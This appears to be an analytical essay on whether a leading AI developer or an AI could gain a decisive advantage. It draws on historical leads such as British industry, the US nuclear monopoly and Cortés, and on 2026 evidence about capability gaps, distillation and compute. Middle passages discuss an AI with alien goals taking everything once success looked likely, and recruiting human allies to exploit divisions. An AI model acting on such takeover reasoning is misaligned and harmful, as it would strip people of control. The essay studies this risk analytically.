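*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) argues that pioneers have gained less each time growth has sped up. Hanson says that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to everyone else. Two of his reasons are that ideas now spread without their owners displacing anyone, and that trading partners find it harder to displace one another.

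He gives no figures, and the lead was bigger than he implies. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that British manufacturing output per person in 1860 was about three times that of France and four times that of Germany. By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain, and Germany had reached about three-quarters of the British level. The lead lasted roughly a century and ended largely because other countries copied British technology. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 having memorised how the latest cotton-spinning machines worked, and British mechanics built textile machines in Belgium. America also had far more land and, eventually, more people.

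Britain's case supports Hanson on how such leads end. It is less reassuring about what a leader can do in the meantime, because Britain ruled the largest empire in history. But it never came close to controlling its main industrial rivals.

The American nuclear monopoly is the favourite example of those who argue that a lead would not last. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, so the American lead was complete but lasted just over four years. It ended because the Soviet Union ran a huge programme of its own and had spies in the American one. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

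A contributor to *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Von Neumann, who knew about the spying, argued for a preventive war. A commenter on Grace's post doubted it would have worked, since the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942.

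For most of the period, the size of the arsenal supports the doubter's view. The United States had 2 nuclear bombs at the end of 1945, 9 at the end of 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947. It reached 50 only in 1948, little more than a year before its monopoly ended. A technological lead gives power only once the leader has produced enough of the technology, which takes factories and time.

The Americans also chose not to try. Yudkowsky would not expect the same restraint from an AI with goals unlike ours. If trading with people were worth 10 to it and taking everything were worth 1,000, it would take everything. This assumes that the AI expects to succeed, and existing nuclear weapons make success much less certain. Guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez on a podcast argue that no country can test a first strike against its real target, so none can be nearly certain that it would work. Even a strike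 that destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would leave 50.

Readers of Grace's summary offered a third case, in which a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and then Pizarro conquered empires of millions. Others replied that the conquests owed much to European diseases, and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. His reply seems right, and it means a decisive advantage could come from exploiting divisions among other people as well as from outproducing them.

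### The gap in 2026

The leading developers' public models are close in capability. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second. The best open-weight models, which anybody can download, are Chinese and trail by some months.

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the field is moving. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much for the same performance, which is a serious handicap in business but far from enough to give the leader world domination.

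Followers catch up partly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation works without access to the stronger model's code, though Yudkowsky expected this kind of transfer to be difficult. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much it helped. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

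Distillation can't take a follower past the leader, and the leader can stop it by keeping its best model private, but then loses the revenue from that model. A company might accept that loss if its internal models sped up its own research enough. Copying would then slow down just as growth sped up, which is the worst combination in the table.

Computing power is harder to copy than a model's abilities. Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Few organisations can match that. A rival that obtained the leader's latest methods would still need the chips to use them. If AI research depends heavily on experiments, unequal access to chips could keep followers behind even when ideas leak quickly. The need for chips could also slow the leader, since no company has as many as it wants.

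The biggest uncertainty is that the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and outsiders get only glimpses of them. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, and OpenAI released the work on 26 October. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. This suggests that the two companies' private models were close in at least one kind of mathematics. It doesn't show how close they were at AI research, which matters more for the feedback loop.

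### Signs of a widening gap

The best measure of a developer's lead would be how long the next developer takes to reach the same level of ability, counting internal models as well as public ones. If that delay grew from one level to the next, the leader would be pulling away for some reason beyond its head start, such as better methods or more chips.

A constant delay between the leader and its rivals would be reassuring only if progress were steady. Anthropic's scores have recently been rising almost twice as fast as before, so a rival that stayed six months behind would now trail by almost twice as many points, even without slowing down.

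Knowing how long companies keep finished models to themselves would also help. If that wait grew from weeks to a year, rivals would have much less to distil, and public rankings would increasingly compare old models. Companies could tell an outside evaluator the date each internal model first passed a fixed set of tests. The evaluator could then publish the time gaps between companies without revealing anyone's methods.
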